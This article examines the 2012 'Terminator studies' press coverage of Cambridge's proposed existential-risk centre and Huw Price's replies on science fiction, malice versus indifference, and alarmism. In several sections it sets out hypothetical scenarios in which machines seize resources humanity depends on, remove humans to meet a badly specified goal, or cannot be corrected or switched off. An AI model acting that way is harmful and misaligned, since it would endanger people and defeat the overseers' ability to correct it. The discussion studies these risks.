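# The press reception of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as "Terminator studies", and Huw Price's replies

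## The proposed centre and its announcement in November 2012

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer were proposing a new research centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), to study technologies that might wipe out the human species. Newspapers and websites in several countries ran the story within two days, and many described it with references to the *Terminator* films, using labels such as "Terminator studies" and "Terminator centre". Huw Price, the philosopher, later replied to this coverage in newspaper essays and, by 2024, in an academic paper on when an unlikely disaster deserves attention.

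### A taxi in Copenhagen

Price came to the subject late and more or less by accident. In the summer of 2011 he was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, after a decade at the University of Sydney, where he directed a Centre for Time. The books that CSER lists under his name are about subjects such as truth, causation and time's arrow. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalled sharing a taxi that summer with a man who thought himself as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) as from heart disease or cancer.

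Jaan Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, the internet calling service, and had sold his shares after eBay bought it. His concern about AI began in 2007, when, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who expected machines cleverer than people to end human civilisation. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than a thousand pieces, and spent most of a year reading them. He then met Yudkowsky, gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked, and began travelling the world to give talks about the danger.

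Tallinn gave one of those talks in Copenhagen on 30 August 2011, at a conference run by FQXi, an organisation that funds research on the foundations of physics. He very probably met Price on this trip. At least one physicist in the audience remained sceptical. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), posted the next day on the blog *Backreaction*, is a good-humoured dismissal, arguing that AI would take much longer to develop than Tallinn believed and that a really intelligent species would not destroy life without a reason. A reader commenting on the post brought up Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, so the comparison seems to have been readily available before the centre existed.

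Price already knew the general idea, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone from the software business. He had asked Tallinn what he was working on, and Tallinn had answered, in part, that he spent his time trying to improve the odds. In Cambridge Price also knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, Astronomer Royal, former president of the Royal Society and then Master of Trinity College, who had published a book on catastrophic risks, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three began working together on a centre. The centre still counts its age from the cab ride, so it celebrated its tenth anniversary nine years after the public announcement (CSER 2021).

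### What the founders meant by their terms

The founders used "existential risk" in a narrow sense, which Price described in 2013 as, roughly, a catastrophic risk to our species that is "our fault" because it arises from human technology. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* defines the term more broadly, as a risk that threatens the existence of our species, which would also cover an asteroid strike or an extreme volcanic eruption. Price left out these natural dangers because he thought that scientists had studied them comparatively well, and that they were arguably smaller than the technological ones, where most of the uncertainty lay.

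Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. The AI of 2012 was "narrow". In Popular Science's example, a chess program could beat the best human players but could not help clean the floor.

Much of the worry about AGI goes back to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good set out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good had trained at Cambridge and worked with Alan Turing on the German codes at Bletchley Park. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first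 ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make.

This argument depends heavily on its definition. A machine defined as better than every engineer at engineering can presumably improve on what engineers have built, including itself. The definition doesn't settle whether each round of improvement would be as easy as the one before. Price put the idea more loosely and cautiously in 2013, suggesting that past a certain point machine intelligence could take over its own improvement, "perhaps exponentially".

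### "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future"

The project was already public before the November announcement. On 29 June, the Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) gave the three founders' names, their list of dangers and a first set of advisers, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Harvard geneticist George Church and David Spiegelhalter, Cambridge's professor of the public understanding of risk. The founders said in it that the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, and that this was itself a cause for concern given the stakes. In August, Price and Tallinn published an article, CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), which likens AI to a suspicious package. They wrote that we let robots deal with suspicious packages, "but what if the robots are the risk?"

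Neither notice seems to have reached many people. The user betterthanwell (2012) posted *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss this sort of danger, and had first heard of the centre an hour earlier.

The University of Cambridge structured its November release more dramatically. It opens with Good sitting down to write his paper in 1965 and does not mention the proposed centre until the fifth paragraph. One sentence there lists the dangers as developments in biotechnology and nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". The "even" is odd, because eleven of the release's twenty paragraphs concern machine intelligence. Nanotechnology and climate change are not mentioned again, and biotechnology appears only once more, in the summary at the top. There is surprisingly little about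 the centre itself. Price hoped it would bring together first-rate people from different disciplines to explore technological risks in the near and far future, and advisers from science, policy, law, risk and computing were signing up. The release includes no budget, staff or research programme.

The release probably emphasised AI partly because every quotation from a founder was Price's, and Price had come to the subject through Tallinn. Rees's name first appears in the sixteenth paragraph, and he is not quoted. He would likely have put the emphasis elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the same kinds of risk, wrote in the discussion under betterthanwell's post that Rees considered biological risks his number one concern and had offered bets on a biological catastrophe with about a million deaths. Tallinn was much more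 concerned about AI. Years later he told Popular Science that the other risks on CSER's list were "really just gateway drugs", topics that might lead people to AI. Price's view was somewhere between theirs. He claimed no great expertise on AI, and by January 2013 he had still not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi. Someone who read only the release would have thought that all three founders ranked the dangers as Tallinn did.

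The University of Cambridge's text does not use the words "Terminator" or "robot", but it contains much that readers could associate with them. It mentions Good's "last invention" and "intelligence explosion", and notes that he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a film in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. It also refers to "extinction-level" risks and a possible "Pandora's box" moment. It reports Tallinn's remark in a taxi that he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price's version in the *New York Times* two months later was slightly weaker, with the chances equal. Even the picture at the top is titled "Light cycles", which is also the name of the racing machines in the science-fiction film *Tron*, though the allusion may not be intentional.

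Price told the university's writer that gorillas are going extinct because humans control the environment in ways that suit humans, and that active hostility has little to do with it. A danger that involves neither malice nor war is nearly the opposite of the plot of The Terminator.

Most of the alarming statements came with qualifications. The technologies "might" pose extinction-level risks, and intelligence "may well" escape the constraints of biology at some point "this century or next". Tallinn feared AI more than cancer "in his pessimistic moments". Directly after mentioning Pandora's box, Price added that he was making no firm forecast, since nobody could yet make one, "but that's the point!" He and Tallinn stressed that their projections were uncertain and treated this as a reason to find out more. Price granted that some of these ideas can seem far-fetched, like science fiction,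 but he called it an additional danger if that appearance kept serious researchers away.

Anyone who read to the end would have seen these hedges, but they were easy to leave out of a news story. Several are only a word or two long, and a reporter who kept Pandora's box and cut the next sentence would have turned a possibility into something like a forecast. Price's remark about science fiction, the one passage that anticipates the coverage, is in the eighteenth paragraph of twenty. The founders also used uncertainty as an argument as well as a caveat. They wanted a centre because "nobody knows", though a reader inclined to dismiss unknown risks could take the same words as a reason not to have one.

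The release's account of Good's paper was inaccurate and somewhat misleading. Good published the paper in *Advances in Computers*, not in *New Scientist* as the release said. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man "need ever make", which the release changed to the last one mankind "will ever make". Good meant that people could stop inventing, but the release's wording could also mean that they die out. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on AI risk, complains that people who quote the passage tend to leave out both Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early and the condition, at the end of the sentence about the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The release included the claim but omitted the condition.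 This makes Good look like a plain optimist whom people are only now "starting to question", although he raised the problem of control in the same sentence that gave the release its title.

The University of Cambridge also treated Good's machine and AGI as the same thing, although Good's machine far surpasses every human being and an AGI need only match one. The release puts the critical moment at the point where computers reach human capacity to write programs and develop their own technology, which starts the explosion earlier than Good did. Good argued from a machine better than any engineer alive, whereas a machine merely as good as an engineer needs some further advantage, such as speed, before it can outpace human engineers. Price and Tallinn had passed over the same gap in August by quoting a joke from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who was asked whether computers would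 ever be as smart as people and answered, "Yes, but only briefly."

### What existed in November 2012

Ó hÉigeartaigh told readers of betterthanwell's post that CSER had published nothing because it did not yet exist "in a practical sense". As he understood it, the centre had founders but no employees and was still raising seed money. He also wrote that CSER had spent the past week on a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign, which he believed was over.

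He had no official part in CSER at the time and was not speaking for his institute, so his account is second-hand. But he was in touch with the founders and sympathetic to them. His institute planned to support the centre, and he was pleased that the term "existential risk" was spreading at all, so he had no obvious motive for inventing a publicity drive. If he was right, the founders had sought press attention before they had any research to show, which makes it less likely that the coverage caught them by surprise.

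The University of Cambridge was not quite consistent about the centre's status. In its release, it wrote that the three men "propose" a centre, but it also called Price one of "CSER's three founders". Price signed his January 2013 essay more exactly, as a co-founder of the project to establish the centre. Tallinn provided the initial money, close to $200,000 according to Popular Science. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the headlines. In 2026 CSER is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and is directed by S. M. Amadae.

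## How the announcement became "Terminator studies"

The first reports were fairly sober. The Associated Press (AP) published *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) on the Sunday of the announcement. The story quoted remarks by Price that are not in the university's release, so he had presumably given the agency an interview. Price said that once intelligence escaped the constraints of biology, people would be exposed to "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The trouble would start when computers directed resources towards their own goals, at the expense of human concerns such as environmental sustainability. The story has no robots and no Terminator, but it does draw on a film in its explanation by mentioning HAL, the computer in *2001*.

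That evening users of the web forum MetaFilter were already discussing the news in *The end of the world is nigh* (2012), with links to reports by AP, the Huffington Post and the technology site TG Daily. By the next day the BBC, the Independent, New Scientist and the Register, a British technology site with a tabloid style, had run the story. Google News was by then listing 119 sources, according to betterthanwell. Much of what these outlets published came from the release, the AP story, the project's website or one another.

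### The BBC's "robot uprising"

Most of the material in the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* also exists elsewhere. A picture of the Terminator robot appears below the headline, with the caption "In The Terminator, the machines start to turn on the humans". The report then says the centre will study biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. This list omits AI, even though the headline is about a robot uprising.

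The reporter probably took the list from the project's introduction. *Robot wars* (2012), a net.wars technology column published at the end of that week, lists the same four items from the introduction in the same order, then remarks that everyone seems to be focusing on robots. "Artificial life" more often refers to engineered organisms, but someone in a hurry may have thought it included thinking machines.

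The next sentence was the most damaging. The BBC reported that the scientists called it "dangerous" to dismiss fears of a "potential robot uprising", but it put only "dangerous" in quotation marks. Price had told AP that people tend to see the subject as "flakey", but that since we don't know how serious the risks are, or the time scale, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". That remark doesn't mention robots, and an uprising would require the hostility that Price had said not to expect. Near the end, the BBC did include his line about machines that are not malicious, but it introduced the line with a reference to "robots and computers", where AP's introduction hadn't mentioned robots.

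The BBC made things slightly worse by cutting the context of a quotation. In AP's story, Price says the founders want "to push it forward in the respectable scientific community", where "it" is the concern that other people find flaky. The BBC put this directly after his prediction that intelligence will escape from the constraints of biology, so a literal reader would think the founders want to push the escape forward. The BBC credited the quotations to another agency, Agence France-Presse (AFP), although AP had all of them. Price may have told both agencies the same thing, or the BBC may have mixed them up.

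Other sites then worked from the BBC's report. The Gipster's *I, Revolution* (2012) reposted a story that cites the BBC but changes the "uprising" to a "robot apocalypse". Eesti.ca's *Risk of a Terminator Style Robot Uprising to be Studied* (2012) reprinted the BBC's text on an Estonian-Canadian site and added the film to the headline. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) attributed the warning about a robot uprising to Price personally, in an interview with AFP. Within two days, a series of small changes had turned a remark about uncertainty into a professor's warning of a robot revolt.

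### Who first wrote "Terminator studies"

The Daily Mail and the Sun both seem to have printed the label "Terminator studies", which Nerlich's survey of British newspaper coverage, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), attributes to "some tabloids". The BBC did not use it. The earliest use with a firm date is from 26 November 2012, when Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* quoted an unnamed article about a centre for "terminator studies" at which "leading academics will study the threat that robots pose to humanity". An Indian agency report of 27 November in Millennium Post, *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'*, has nearly the same words and credits the Mail, as does an almost identical text in The Indian Panorama. The unnamed article was therefore very probably the Mail's.

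The Mail may not have been the first to use "Terminator studies". The Mail and the Sun also both refer to the "four greatest threats" to the human species, listing AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The university's release has no such ranking and does not mention nuclear war. Satherley (2012), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, a New Zealand report dated 25 November, took the "four greatest threats" from the Huffington Post, so some text with that phrase was circulating on the first day, and it may well have included "Terminator studies".

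The origin of "Terminator studies" is uncertain. The Sunday Times is the obvious candidate, because it came out on Sundays, had the same owner as the Sun, and ran an article that people close to the project were unhappy with. Commenting on betterthanwell's post, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the article "a bit unfortunate" and said his colleagues in Oxford weren't too impressed with the journalist's work. He explained that the more controversial statements were the journalist's own thoughts, but that someone skimming could take them for the founders', as he had at first. Another reader complained of "serious errors" but didn't name them in the thread. The one passage that Nerlich quotes from the paper is sensible and contains neither phrase. In it, Rees distinguishes the damage people do collectively to the environment from the growing power of individuals in a networked world, where a pandemic or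 a computer breakdown can cascade.

The label usually appears in quotation marks, but none of these outlets names anyone who had used it. *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, in Manchester's student newspaper The Mancunion, says the centre is "being dubbed" this. Blitz Quotidiano's *La rivolta delle macchine* told Italian readers that the institution had been renamed the "Terminator Centre", a name newspapers were by then using. RTTNews' *Cambridge Univ To Open Center For "terminator-like Studies"* also got the centre's real name wrong, calling it the Centre for the study of "External Risk".

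### Quotations in the Sun and elsewhere

Fox News carried the Sun's text in the United States. Its *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University* (2015), a print version dated three years too late, credits the Sun and has two stills from Orion Pictures, which released the first Terminator film. It reports Price as saying that machines have surpassed humans in chess, flying, driving, financial trading and several kinds of recognition, and that by building intelligent machines people might hand the planet over to "intelligences that are simply indifferent to us".

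Both sentences in the Sun's quotation appear nearly word for word in the article that Price and Tallinn had written in August, which also ran as The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*. There they are many paragraphs apart, and the second is part of a summary of what "the pessimists" believe, introduced with the words "according to this pessimistic view". The Sun joined them into one short statement by Price and left out both the pessimists and Tallinn's co-authorship. Price could have repeated himself to a reporter, but the match is so close that somebody more likely copied the lines from the article. He had sympathy for the pessimistic view, so the quotation was hardly a fabrication, but it presented as his own fear something he had attributed to others. It also undercuts the story around it, because an intelligence that is "simply indifferent" is a poor match for the "genocidal Skynet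 system" mentioned three paragraphs earlier.

The Sun correctly attributed the phrase "low-probability high-consequence" events to Rees. The Mancunion quotes it from a blog post he wrote for the Guardian, which uses the recent financial crash as the example. Higher Ed Dive, an American education news site that worked from the Fox text, changed the phrase to "low-probability high-risk" and used the plot of the Terminator films as the example.

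The Register's headline was "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES". The line under it, "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", looks like another quotation, but nobody had said it. Tallinn's remark in the taxi was about his own chance of dying in an AI accident, as he saw it in his pessimistic moments. The article itself was more careful, describing Tallinn as "sometimes" feeling this way. Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) then quoted Price on gorillas and attributed the words to "an interview yesterday with The Register", although they appear in the university's release.

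### How common the film references were

One LessWrong reader checked the 16 news stories linked in betterthanwell's post and found that eight had a picture from the Terminator series and 11 named the film in the text. Only New Scientist had no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or of Arnold Schwarzenegger, the films' star. This was an informal count of a hand-picked list, so it can't give a proportion for the press as a whole. It also groups very different articles together. The Guardian's counts as a Terminator story because of its header, although Rees wrote the text, which the same reader found short, clear and free of science fiction. Another commenter heard a clip of "Hasta la vista, baby" on the American radio network NPR.

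Tone was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Gizmodo joked about robot overlords but still picked out Price's point that an enemy need not be malicious to be dangerous. *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012), in the Independent, ran mostly AP material under an alarming headline, with a photograph of a Toyota robot playing the violin. New Scientist's report, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), mentioned no film but listed "robots that escape our control" first among the dangers, before nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change.

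Metro's *Hasta la vista, humanity... Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* probably went furthest. The free newspaper reported that scientists were "preparing for a robot uprising" and asked an outside author, Massimo Barbato, how the attack would begin. He thought it would start as a computer virus. Metro also attributed to the researchers a warning that technology was advancing "unchecked and unabated", but the university's writer had written that phrase, with "for the most part" in front of it.

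Some outlets mocked the founders themselves. Maclean's ran the headline *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, although the group included a co-founder of Skype. Brooks (2012) called Rees a "noted doom-monger" in the New Statesman article *Waiting for the end of the world*.

### Sandberg's explanation

The Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg wrote about the coverage in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post that opens with six of the headlines. The "silliness heuristic" is his name for the habit of quickly dismissing a message because it looks silly, without weighing it. The habit saves time and filters out a lot of nonsense, but Sandberg objects that people learned what looks silly from past experience, which is a bad guide to unprecedented dangers.

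On this account, a claim can look silly in four ways. Epistemic silliness is the familiar kind, where the claim sounds absurd or wildly improbable, or no credible expert seems to support it. A claim is practically silly if it would make no difference to the listener whether it were true. It is socially silly if considering it would make the listener look foolish or put them in low-status company. It is politically silly if discussing it would harm the listener's community, violate sacred values, or get nowhere for lack of supporters.

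The effect of the Terminator framing is mostly social. A picture of a red-eyed robot can make a professor or grant committee interested in Price's claims about indifferent machines look as if they are taking a science fiction film seriously, though it is no evidence against those claims. Sandberg thinks silliness spreads by association, so a message that resembles a silly one gets the same reception whatever its merits.

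Sandberg describes four steps by which the press produces this effect. First, reporters look for whatever grabs attention, and staid Cambridge contemplating wild future threats makes a good contrast. Second, they illustrate the story with images their readers already share. For automation gone wrong, that means the Terminator, even if the researchers have clearly explained that they mean something else. Third, the media copy one another, adding distortion each time. Finally, the public, including journalists, form their idea of the subject from these images, which then shape the next story.

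The first three steps fit the Cambridge coverage well. Metro began with the research one expects of Britain's top universities, Maclean's finished with the Blitz and the bubonic plague, and the copying is easy to follow from AP to the BBC to the sites that used the BBC. There is less evidence for the last step. The Skynet comment about Tallinn's Copenhagen talk shows that the association was older than these headlines, but Sandberg did not measure whether readers became more dismissive, and he was hardly a neutral observer, since he worked on such risks himself. He also exaggerated a little when he said the headlines were "invariably" illustrated with robot heads, since only half of the LessWrong sample had a Terminator picture.

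The MetaFilter discussion suggests that people would have joked about the centre even without the Terminator, though one forum is a small sample. The opening post linked to the university and to AP's sober story, and nobody in the thread mentioned the Terminator, but people still made jokes. The most popular comment imagined the centre as the cast of a television series, with a wisecracking former SAS sergeant and a robot dog that begins to show signs of becoming self-aware.

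Sandberg considered how the founders might have avoided this and found a drawback in each option. They could have announced a boring programme for "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then the newspapers would have ignored them, and so, probably, would the public and the people who award grants. Talking only to important people would not have helped much, because they use the same heuristic and often care more about looking foolish. Researchers can also play down whatever sounds radical, but then they avoid what ambitious research should aim for, and they soon start trying to keep bolder colleagues quiet. Sandberg preferred to build up slowly, from one sensible proposition to the next, until the audience accepts a conclusion it would once have laughed at. That can take a lifetime and can't be done in a press release.

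### The release's share, and what the publicity gained

Cambridge's release gave reporters vivid material, including Pandora's box, the remark about cancer and a great deal about machine intelligence. Its closing joke about surviving to the university's millennium supplied the contrast with old Cambridge that Sandberg describes. Reporters who made AI the story were following the university's lead, but the press added the robots, the uprising and the Terminator. The release could be reported with few of these additions. Apart from the label and one mention of the films, The Mancunion's article consists largely of accurate quotations from Price and Rees.

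More careful briefing might not have changed this much. In a comment on *Article in the Guardian about CSER*, a LessWrong post about a later feature, one of the researchers involved said the journalist was conscientious and had asked for reading material beforehand. But the catastrophe scenarios the researcher supplied were "distinctly less sensational" than the printed ones and had many more qualifiers.

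The founders did get attention, which they seem to have wanted. Betterthanwell noted that the older institutes in the field did not often get this much, and guessed that the number of people who had heard the term "existential risk" had doubled several times in a day. Nerlich found that the term became prominent in the British media in 2012, and that the centre and Rees dominated the discussion there for some time afterwards. One LessWrong commenter thought the film was a useful starting point. In the commenter's conversations, people started with the Terminator and moved on through drones and Skynet to general AI, each stopping where they were comfortable. This is a fair reply to Sandberg, but it only helps with people who move beyond the film, and a newspaper reader usually has nobody to continue the conversation with.

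It is harder to say whether the headlines brought the centre more tangible benefits. Two months later Price published an essay in the *New York Times* saying that worrying about catastrophe may have "image problems", rather like wearing a seat belt in a taxi. By September 2013 The Independent was reporting that Stephen Hawking and Lord May, a former government chief scientist, belonged to the group. But it also named George Church, who was already an adviser before the announcement, and the initial funding still came from Tallinn.

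## Price's replies to the charges of science fiction and alarmism

Price's published answers mostly address not the headlines themselves but older doubts that the Terminator pictures made easier to express: that the subject is science fiction, that hostile robots are absurd, that people like Price exaggerate, and that machines will never be capable enough for any of it to matter.

### Science fiction and respectability

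*The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an open letter to CSER published by The Hooded Utilitarian, made the most interesting version of the science fiction charge. Its author, an English professor who studies superheroes, was pleased to find people willing to look sillier than a scholar of superheroes, and pointed out that the founders were the ones taking James Cameron's film seriously. As evidence, the professor quoted Price and Tallinn's advice, from their August article, to "stop treating intelligent machines as the stuff of science fiction". Price and Tallinn had wanted to move the discussion away from the films, but the professor took their advice to mean that they believed one.

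The jokes accompany a serious criticism. The professor had gone through CSER's reading list with a book club and thought the ideas belonged to the nineteenth century. H. G. Wells warned in 1891 of some humble creature that might one day rise and "sweep homo away", and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* has a "race of devils" that threatens the human species. "Why do you talk about technology as a species?" the professor asked. The professor thought that people who said machines might conquer humans, or merge with them until "our humanity" is lost, were unintentionally borrowing from the rhetoric of eugenics and racial purity.

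The professor's complaint about vocabulary is fair, though he or she took quotations from a list of articles and lectures and addressed them all to the founders as "you". It is weaker as an argument about risk, because a fear can resemble an old novel and still be correct. The professor did not deny that the technologies might be as harmful as CSER suggested, and ended the letter by asking the founders to carry on, with better metaphors.

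Price answered in the university's release that a reputation for being far-fetched is itself a danger if it keeps researchers away from a real risk. Good had made a similar plea in the 1960s. Price quoted him in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his written evidence to a parliamentary committee in April 2016. Good had admitted that his remarks might appear fanciful, but they seemed to him "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction". Price told the committee that it would be a mistake to leave the issue to another decade or generation because it seemed too hard or too much like science fiction.

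Price's answer is conditional. If the risk is real, ignoring it because of its reputation is obviously bad, but a critic who thinks the risk is imaginary can agree with that and remain unconvinced. Price does have a good reply to anyone who treats the reputation itself as a sufficient reason not to investigate the risk.

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalled telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that people regarded some of the topics they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important. They decided CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the standing of Cambridge and of their supporters to move neglected subjects away from the fringes. Price was writing ten years later, but he had used the word "flakey" to the Associated Press in 2012, so his recollection is probably accurate.

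The problem he described also predated the headlines. Price had arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge in February 2012. In *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024), he recalled that some of the organisers worried the topic was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. In his 2020 article for the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's *Philosophy at Cambridge*, he used the phrase "too flaky" instead.

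Price later called the extreme form of this problem a "reputation trap", a term he introduced in a 2015 essay on cold fusion. A subject is in the trap when its reputation is so bad that mainstream researchers treat it as off-limits, and anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks their own reputation. People who have already lost their standing this way cannot recover it by argument, because their poor reputation counts against whatever evidence they offer.

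AI risk in 2012 fits this definition only partly, because the subject was faintly embarrassing but not untouchable. The organisers hesitated, but Tallinn gave his lecture. Well-known scientists had put their names to the project months before the press noticed it, and Rees does not seem to have lost any standing by helping to found it.

Cambridge's name shows, at most, that some eminent people think it worth asking whether machines will become dangerous, and eminence in cosmology or the philosophy of time doesn't make anyone an authority on computers. Price did not quite claim otherwise. He wanted CSER to help find out which neglected risks needed attention and which "could safely be left on the sidelines", and he admitted that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated by later work. But the university's prestige can get a bad idea examined as easily as a good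 one, and newspaper readers who see its name may well assume that the idea has already been examined and found sound.

The founders were relying on Cambridge's prestige to make the subject respectable, but for a few days in November it mainly drew press coverage. In the short run it probably also made the joke funnier. Grist, an American environmental magazine, got much of its comedy from a "fancypants British university" worrying about killer robots.

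### Hostile robots and indifferent machines

Grist's writer said that the Terminator films would soon count as documentaries and called the Cambridge group "robot-fearers". The writer also joked that it was a small comfort that the robots would kill Price first, out of irritation at having to learn to pronounce "Huw". But the same article quotes Price as worrying about machines that are "not malicious", so he was not predicting robots that kill out of irritation.

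He and Tallinn had set out the reasoning in The Conversation three months earlier, mostly as the view of "the pessimists". Humans value love, happiness and even survival because of their evolutionary history, which they share with the higher animals but not with computer programs. So there is no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would share these values. There is little reason to expect hostility either, since hostility is also an animal emotion. Such machines might instead be indifferent, caring about people roughly as much as a driver cares about the bugs on the windscreen.

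Price used the gorilla to illustrate what indifference can do. Humans, the more intelligent species, are pushing gorillas towards extinction without hating them, so a machine's lack of a motive for hatred is no reassurance. The comparison gives less reason to think that a machine would behave as humans do. Humans take over land because they evolved to survive and multiply, and Price and Tallinn had just argued that machines lack this history. A machine without animal drives might have no drive to take over another species' habitat. The comparison also invites the professor's question about species, because it treats AI as a rival animal.

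The columnist Gwynne Dyer raised a similar doubt in *Existential risks*, published in Hürriyet Daily News. Dyer accepted that machines would one day process data faster than brains do, but asked why that should matter more than building a machine that can lift more than a person. Dyer thought it would matter only if fast processing brought self-awareness and motives, and could find no useful evidence either way. Even then, Dyer suggested, the assumption that any equally able being must be a rival might be paranoia left over from tens of millions of years of competition.

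Price gave a better example for this objection in his *New York Times* essay. He reported that people who worry about AI often expect the main threat to come from accidents with "dumb optimizers". These are machines with simple goals, such as making IKEA furniture, that work out that they could produce vastly more by taking control of resources that people depend on. An automated furniture factory could do this without self-awareness or ill will, and it is not much like a species. "Dumb" is slightly misleading, though, because a machine that could work out how to seize the world's resources, and then do it, would have to be extremely capable, even if its goal were simple. The example therefore answers the doubt about motives but not the doubt about ability.

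Price remarked in the Cambridge alumni magazine that an AI, especially one that arose by accident, would probably not share human values. After reading this, Baron (2013), in *Artificial intelligence and values*, considered why people could not simply correct a machine that had the wrong values. Baron pointed out that a machine could make every decision it faced without having anything people would recognise as values. For example, it might always do whatever minimised entropy on Earth, and choose at random when that rule gave no answer.

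Correcting such a machine could be hard. Baron argued that if programmers only overrode its bad decisions one by one, the underlying system would stay the same and go wrong again in the first situation they had not foreseen. To fix the system itself, they would have to find its values in the software. In a system that had developed by itself, as a neural network does, the values and the method of deciding might be too intertwined to separate. People might also be unable to switch the machine off if they had come to depend on it for food and clean water. Baron was speculating, but his argument fills a gap in Price's, because Price explained why a machine's values might differ from ours but not why the difference would last.

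Price's account improved later. In 2012 he had told the Associated Press about computers that direct resources towards "their own goals", which left it unclear where the goals come from. About five years later, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the journalist Richard Sergay asked him how machines could destroy people if people had programmed them. Price compared the problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and should have been more precise. A machine told to make a city run efficiently might find that the best solution was to remove the humans who clog up the public spaces. This version requires only a powerful machine and a badly specified instruction, which people give all the time, rather than an AI that arises by accident or has wants of its own.

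Price's distinction between malice and indifference is a good reply to comparisons with *The Terminator*, but it does not cover machines that people build to be hostile, and it can make armed robots sound more fanciful than they were. Wendy Grossman, who wrote the net.wars column, was glad that the founders were thinking about AI, but thought the real threat from killer machines had nothing to do with superhuman intelligence. The week before the announcement, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians. Grossman added that partly automated weapons are already dangerous, because an operator with seconds to decide will usually accept the machine's suggestion.

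Some readers understood the distinction. In the LessWrong discussion *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* (2013), one commenter called Price's essay one of the only mainstream articles to show an understanding that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious, and praised him for leaving out the Terminator and Asimov's laws of robotics. These readers already agreed with Price, and several complained that the newspaper's own commenters had missed the point.

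### Alarmism

Few commentators called Price himself an alarmist. The New Statesman applied the phrase "noted doom-monger" to Rees. Grist probably came closest to criticizing Price personally when it predicted that nobody would invite him to address a garden club or a society of "Maybe it's not that bad-ers".

In his *New York Times* essay, Price disclaimed expertise and was less pessimistic than Tallinn had been in the taxi. He noted that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic either. He also included a view that an alarmist would probably have left out, that of a Cambridge zoologist who worried far more about designer bacteria and found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched.

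The essay is much less restrained about the stakes. Price thought there were "strong reasons to think" that humanity was nearing "one of the most significant moments in our entire history", and he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through it in reasonable shape. He asked his opponents more than once whether they would bet their grandchildren on being right. His modest claims about the likelihood of a disaster are consistent with his dramatic language about how bad it would be, but readers will tend to remember the question about their grandchildren.

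Asking for grounds for confidence is also a problem because hardly anyone can give compelling ones for a technology that does not exist yet. Many future inventions would fail the same test, so Price needed a reason to single out AI, which has to come from his argument about what machines will be able to do.

Price eventually estimated the risks when asked in the Templeton interview. As a rough guess, he put both AI and synthetic biology "somewhere in the range of naught to 10 percent" for the current century, and said, "I'm not an expert, I'm a philosopher." He also called the risk "certainly non negligible", which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at zero. The top of the range is very high for an existential risk, and the range is so wide that it mostly reflects how little he thought anyone knew.

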